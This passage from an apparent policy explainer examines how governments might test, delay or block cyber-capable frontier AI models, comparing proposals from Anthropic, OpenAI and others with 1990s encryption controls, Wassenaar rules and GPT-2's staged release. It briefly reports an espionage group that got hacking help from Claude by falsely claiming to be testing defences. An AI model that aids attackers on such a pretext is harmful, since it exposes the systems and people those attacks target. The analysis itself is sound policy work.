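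| Use several suppliers, with notice periods in contracts | Work can continue if one model disappears | A contract can't override a government order |
| Negotiate guarantees with the US government | Advance consultation and exemptions for allies | A later administration could break the promise |
| Share computing centres with neighbours | More capacity than a small country could afford | The centres still depend on imported chips |
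| Improve basic security | Protection against most known attacks | It may not stop the strongest new models |

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should instead spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that can run existing models, and practise switching to them. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends running it on a system with at least 64 specialised chips. Countries should store the model weights themselves, because a foreign hosting service can also cut them off.

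They also advise organisations to use suppliers from different producer countries where possible, which in practice means combining American and Chinese models. This spreads the risk of losing access, but a ministry could hardly send details of its unpatched systems to a Chinese company. Running a Chinese model locally avoids that problem, although the model's origin may still worry security officials. China could also stop its companies from publishing their best future models.

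Government guarantees would be the most direct response to an order like the one in June, but they are hard to make credible. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could deny the GPS signal in a crisis. Guarantees may also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips and investment.

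The authors think a small country's money is best spent on better basic security, because the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses. The Zero Energy result in December makes that argument somewhat less reassuring, even allowing for the test's caveats. After the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and told them to disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet, TRT Haber reports.

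Woodward and Rogoyski respond to the objection that export controls on software eventually fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that controls fail slowly, and that a country without the best models can suffer real harm in the meantime. Open-weight models are about five months behind the best models, which may limit that harm, though it could last longer for the abilities where open-weight models trail most. The September request to withhold models from AISI, which came after their paper, suggests that the June order was not a one-off.

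### The Paris Call and shared testing

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts could be useful, since some victims of the 2026 break-ins had not noticed them. But each company can decide when outside testing is appropriate, and an American signer could still withhold a model at the US government's request.

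The Paris Call does not solve the problem of repeated tests. If the United States, Britain and the EU each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, testing would take up three of the five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. The governments could instead test at the same time or agree to accept each other's results, which is called mutual recognition.

To rely on another government's result, officials would need to know which version of the model it tested, with which tools and token limit, and whether the safeguards were on. Common software would help, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing framework. But the American benchmark is classified, and a foreign government can't sensibly accept a score from a test it isn't allowed to see.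 The United States would have to share the benchmark with trusted allies or agree with them on a separate one.

Each government would also have to trust the others to keep the model secure and to report the flaws they use it to find, rather than exploit them for spying. They could inspect one another's laboratories and retest a sample of models. AISI and CAISI have already worked together on Kimi K3, but its developer was about to publish the weights anyway, so sharing it risked little.

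More than 30 countries already accept certificates for security products such as firewalls from one another's approved schemes, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The NSA runs the American scheme. Since 2014, however, these countries have generally accepted only the more basic evaluations automatically, and a country can refuse a certificate on national security grounds. Tests of AI models' hacking ability are closer to the sensitive cases that the arrangement leaves to each country.

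Even if governments fully recognize each other's test results, they might make different decisions from the same result. A country whose hospitals patch their software slowly could reasonably want a longer delay than others. An agreement could therefore cover the measurements and let each government decide about release.

Britain wants to start work on common standards during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. One of its four aims is for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Without American support,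 other countries could agree on how to test a frontier model but still need US permission to get one.

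## Should a government be able to stop a release?

Most people accept that governments should test cyber-capable models, but they disagree about what officials should be able to do when a test finds that a model is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute wants the government to be able to block a release, and Anthropic accepts such a power if a law sets fair rules for it. OpenAI has proposed compulsory tests without a veto. Free-market critics worry about delay, and civil libertarians worry about how officials would use the power. Both sides can cite the American encryption controls of the 1990s, an international agreement on hacking tools and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019.

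### Supporters of a power to block

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed Executive Order 14409 but called it insufficient. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked for mandatory review of the most powerful models and a power to block those that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). The institute had argued earlier that only Anthropic's choice kept Mythos Preview from a broad release. Another non-profit, the Alliance for Secure AI, asked Congress to make the review mandatory, according to California Insider.

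Some of the president's allies also wanted more than a voluntary scheme. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him in May to require testing of advanced models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing for stricter controls on models like Mythos, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

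In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered his company to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that standard.

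Under the company's June framework (Anthropic, 2026), an agency could use such a power if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court. Officials with a grudge could then do little against a developer with a clean evaluation, but the agency would also struggle to act if its own staff could see something the evaluator had missed.

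Some politicians think a power to block releases is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They object to building such systems at all, and a power to block releases would not cover a model that a company only uses internally.

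### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes that the most capable models go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough staff and money. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

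Under this plan, a developer that ignored a bad result would mainly risk embarrassment. That could be enough to deter a company with large business customers, but is less likely to deter one with little reputation to lose. The deadline would also put pressure on CAISI, whose budget is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet and policymakers would have to build much of it.

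OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 did not make it more supportive of government control. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said it gave officials customers' names and received feedback on them. When the preview began, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because such a process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

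By September OpenAI was asking for stricter rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane still referred readers to the June plan, so the article does not seem to endorse a veto.

In their October letters to California, the two companies still differed on how to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model once an independent check had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises, for example by halting a training run or cutting an agent off from its tools, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). OpenAI's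 version works faster if the developer agrees that there is a threat, but Anthropic's also covers developers that disagree.

### Opponents of the review

David Sacks, who helped stop the May draft, wrote on X around that time that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". He reportedly warned Trump that a review could help China catch up. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reports that technology companies wanted a window of 14 days instead of 90.

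Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute doubted that the government could keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, 90-day reviews would leave officials with about six models under review at any time. The 30 days in the signed order would leave them with about two, which looks manageable.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the comparison with drug approval. He argues that drugs are stable, well-understood products, while AI models can behave differently in use than they did in tests. He prefers light-touch coordination, in which a stronger CAISI sees developers' findings early and infrastructure operators get the best defensive tools sooner. His argument is a reason not to treat one test as final approval, but a government could still have the power to withdraw a model later, which would be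 more useful if tests before release are unreliable.

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. He considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies.

### Who pays for an attack?

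An early release can be profitable for a developer even when it is bad for society, because other people bear much of the damage from an attack. Suppose that releasing a model one month early earns a company $200 million, and that there is a 1 percent chance that attackers will use it to do $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company a tenth of any damage, it expects to lose only $50 million, so it still profits from the early release. These numbers are invented, but the company would make the same decision with many other numbers.

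Courts could in principle solve this problem by making developers pay for all the damage they carelessly cause. A company that expected to pay the full $500 million would wait. But few companies could pay $50 billion, and a victim may never find out which model the attacker used. Amodei supports keeping developers liable but denies that liability alone can ensure safety. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

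Developers will sometimes release a model too early, but that doesn't mean officials will choose better, since they don't bear the losses from a needless delay. Blocking a model also prevents little damage if attackers can download another that is just as good at hacking.

### Would a voluntary scheme hold?

A voluntary scheme works only while developers are willing to take part, and they are least likely to be willing when a delay would hurt them most. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026), expects careful companies to take part and careless ones to decline and face no consequences. In the same article, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations is more optimistic and expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later.

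The record so far partly supports Ferren. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without being asked. But if officials' account is right, persuasion failed in the one known case where a company disagreed about the danger, and only then did they issue the Fable 5 order. OpenAI cooperated after that order, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what companies would do if the government could not compel them.

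Competition adds to the difficulty. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called the delay very substantial given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. A rule that applied equally to all American developers would let each be careful without falling behind the others, but it would not bind developers in China.

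### Could officials misuse the power?

Critics can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened to shut it out of defence contracting, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the label in March. She wrote that the law did not support the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In a later ruling, she wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

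The courts did restrain the government there, but a company can lose a great deal before a judge steps in. A power over releases would let the government do more harm to a developer than a procurement label can, because it could cut off all of the developer's customers at once. It could also give the NSA longer to use a model for spying before anyone else had it.

Officials may also want to control access for reasons unrelated to attacks. Before the June order, Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed American permission to share Mythos. PPC Land reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, the US government opposed sharing the model widely with other governments because it wanted to keep its lead in AI.

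Supporters of a statute reply that the government can act even without one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has called the alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein argued on 26 May that without a settled process, the White House would respond to a crisis under pressure and probably overreach. The order against Anthropic came 17 days later. Their prediction was good, but a settled process might not have prevented the order, since Trump had already signed the voluntary scheme and officials used a different law anyway.

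A statute would therefore restrain officials only if it replaced their other powers over releases as well as adding a new one. It would also need published standards, so that a company could show that officials had treated a competitor's similar model differently. Anthropic's framework includes a duty of equal treatment. The government's current framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*), so nobody outside the government could check whether officials were meeting such a duty under it.

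### Do the rules favour large companies?

A review costs roughly the same whoever developed the model. A review that cost $5 million in staff time and computing would take 10 percent of the annual revenue of a company with $50 million in sales, but 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Large developers might therefore welcome rules that their smaller competitors could not afford.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the large companies' safety concerns are genuine. But he observes that cheaper models threaten these companies' business just as they seek money from investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A commercial motive is a good reason to read the companies' proposals closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. Self-interest alone also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic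 kept supporting a power to block releases after it lost its two best models to a badly run version of that power.

Lehane's answer is to apply the rules only to the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. That spares small companies most of the burden but, as usual, leaves out small, specialised hacking models. The government could instead cover every capable model and pay for small developers' tests.

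Choosing trusted partners may distort competition more than testing does. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this choice lets officials pick winners and losers, because companies outside the group may be less prepared for new attacks. A security company with early access to a model could also improve its products months before its rivals. Published criteria for choosing partners would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

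### Delay, defenders and China

Part of OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 was that defenders had to wait. A complete ban is worse for defenders, because a staged release at least gives some of them a head start, although maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws the models found. Anyone who can block a release should therefore be able to exempt vetted defenders from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took two weeks to do that for Mythos 5 in June.

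The effect on competition with China depends on what the government delays. A developer can train its next model while officials test the finished one, so delaying a release reduces sales and feedback from users more than technical progress. An order to stop training would shrink the lead over China much more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated in January that China was about six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A 30-day review would use up a sixth of that lead if all work stopped during it.

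Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the same article, expects sudden American restrictions to make open Chinese models an attractive backup for some customers. He also thinks America's large advantage in chips and data centres gives the administration little reason to hold back. This suggests that the government could conduct short, predictable reviews without losing many customers, but that unpredictable shutdowns could drive customers away even if each one is brief.

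Restricting one company has limited value if its competitors' models are less safe. "You're only as safe as the least safe model on the market," Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

### Is a model protected speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone can publish. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code like his was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or effective review by a court.

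The ruling is a weak precedent because the court withdrew it to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before the new hearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects source code but said the government could still regulate what code does if it had a strong enough interest. A third court applied similar reasoning in 2001 and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

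Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but a model's weights can be a trillion numbers, and nobody reads them for ideas. Still, researchers study and discuss weights, and a developer may publish them to contribute to science. The arguments differ for a closed model, because the developer sells access instead of publishing the weights, though users still receive information from the model. No court has settled how these arguments apply to a dangerous model.

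The government could most easily defend stopping a company from selling a closed service because of demonstrated hacking ability. It would have the most difficulty defending a ban on a researcher publishing weights, which is a problem because published weights can't be recalled. The objections in Bernstein's case suggest that a law might survive a court challenge if it had narrow published standards, a short deadline and a quick decision by a judge.

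### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Bernstein's dispute was part of a wider conflict over encryption exports. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so that its spies could keep reading foreigners' messages. The only encryption that companies could easily export was weak, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used his colleagues' idle computers to try enough of them to break a message in eight days.

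Strong encryption became available abroad despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case. The controls exempted printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The government allowed most exports of strong encryption in January 2000.

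Some of the damage outlasted the rule by 15 years. Many websites and browsers kept support for the weakened encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it. These attacks, called FREAK and Logjam, put ordinary users at risk, including Americans.

This history is a strong warning against controls on open-weight models, which people can copy as easily as PGP. It applies less to closed models, because their users never receive a copy. Training a frontier model also takes enormous computing power, while a competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description. Encryption is mainly defensive, so the controls weakened the security of the people they were supposed to protect, but a cyber-capable model helps attackers as well as defenders. The encryption controls also had no fixed end, while a delay of a month or two would not leave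 weakened software in use for decades.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013, its members added controls on systems that create or operate "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing it, because they wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Intrusion software roughly means software that evades a computer's protections to take data or change how programs run.

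Security researchers develop the same things in order to report flaws. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands of licences and that its engineers in different countries would not be able to discuss a flaw freely. That year HP found the legal position too complicated and withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Tokyo where contestants would have shown their exploits to software makers.

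The department shelved its proposal. American negotiators then spent two years seeking changes, with help from Katie Moussouris, the security expert who later criticised the Fable 5 order. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States' own version took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

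The controls had some use against spyware, though the market for it survived. In 2016, for example, Italy withdrew the general export licence of the surveillance company Hacking Team, which forced it to seek permission for individual sales outside the European Union.

The 2015 case is closely relevant to any rule that defines dangerous AI by technique. People write exploits both to attack systems and to report bugs, so a ban on models that write exploits would affect both uses. The case is less relevant to the burden of a review, because officials would make one decision per model instead of licensing thousands of conversations between researchers. The June order resembled the 2015 proposal more than a review does, because it applied to every foreign person, including a company's own foreign engineers.

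Copying the 2017 exemption would not be enough for AI models. That exemption depends on why someone shares the information, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got help from Claude by falsely claiming to test defences. Officials or developers need to check who the user is as well as the user's stated purpose.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, and withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had released their own version of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

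No wave of harm followed the full release either, but the nine-month delay was of some use. Outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest version's text. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it was not selling GPT-2. The company would find it much harder to hold back a major product for nine months today.

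The evidence of danger is stronger for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2, and defenders can make better use of a delay because they can patch software flaws. They had no similar fix for readers' tendency to believe fake news. But the speed at which GPT-2 was copied is still relevant, because the graduates' version came six months after GPT-2 was announced, and open-weight models now take about that long to match closed ones at hacking.

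A government with the power to block any model that people might misuse could have blocked GPT-2 in 2019, using the developer's own warning as evidence. A law that required officials to show that a model had a dangerous ability, and that attackers could not already get that ability elsewhere, would probably have let GPT-2 through. Mythos Preview could have met both conditions in April 2026.
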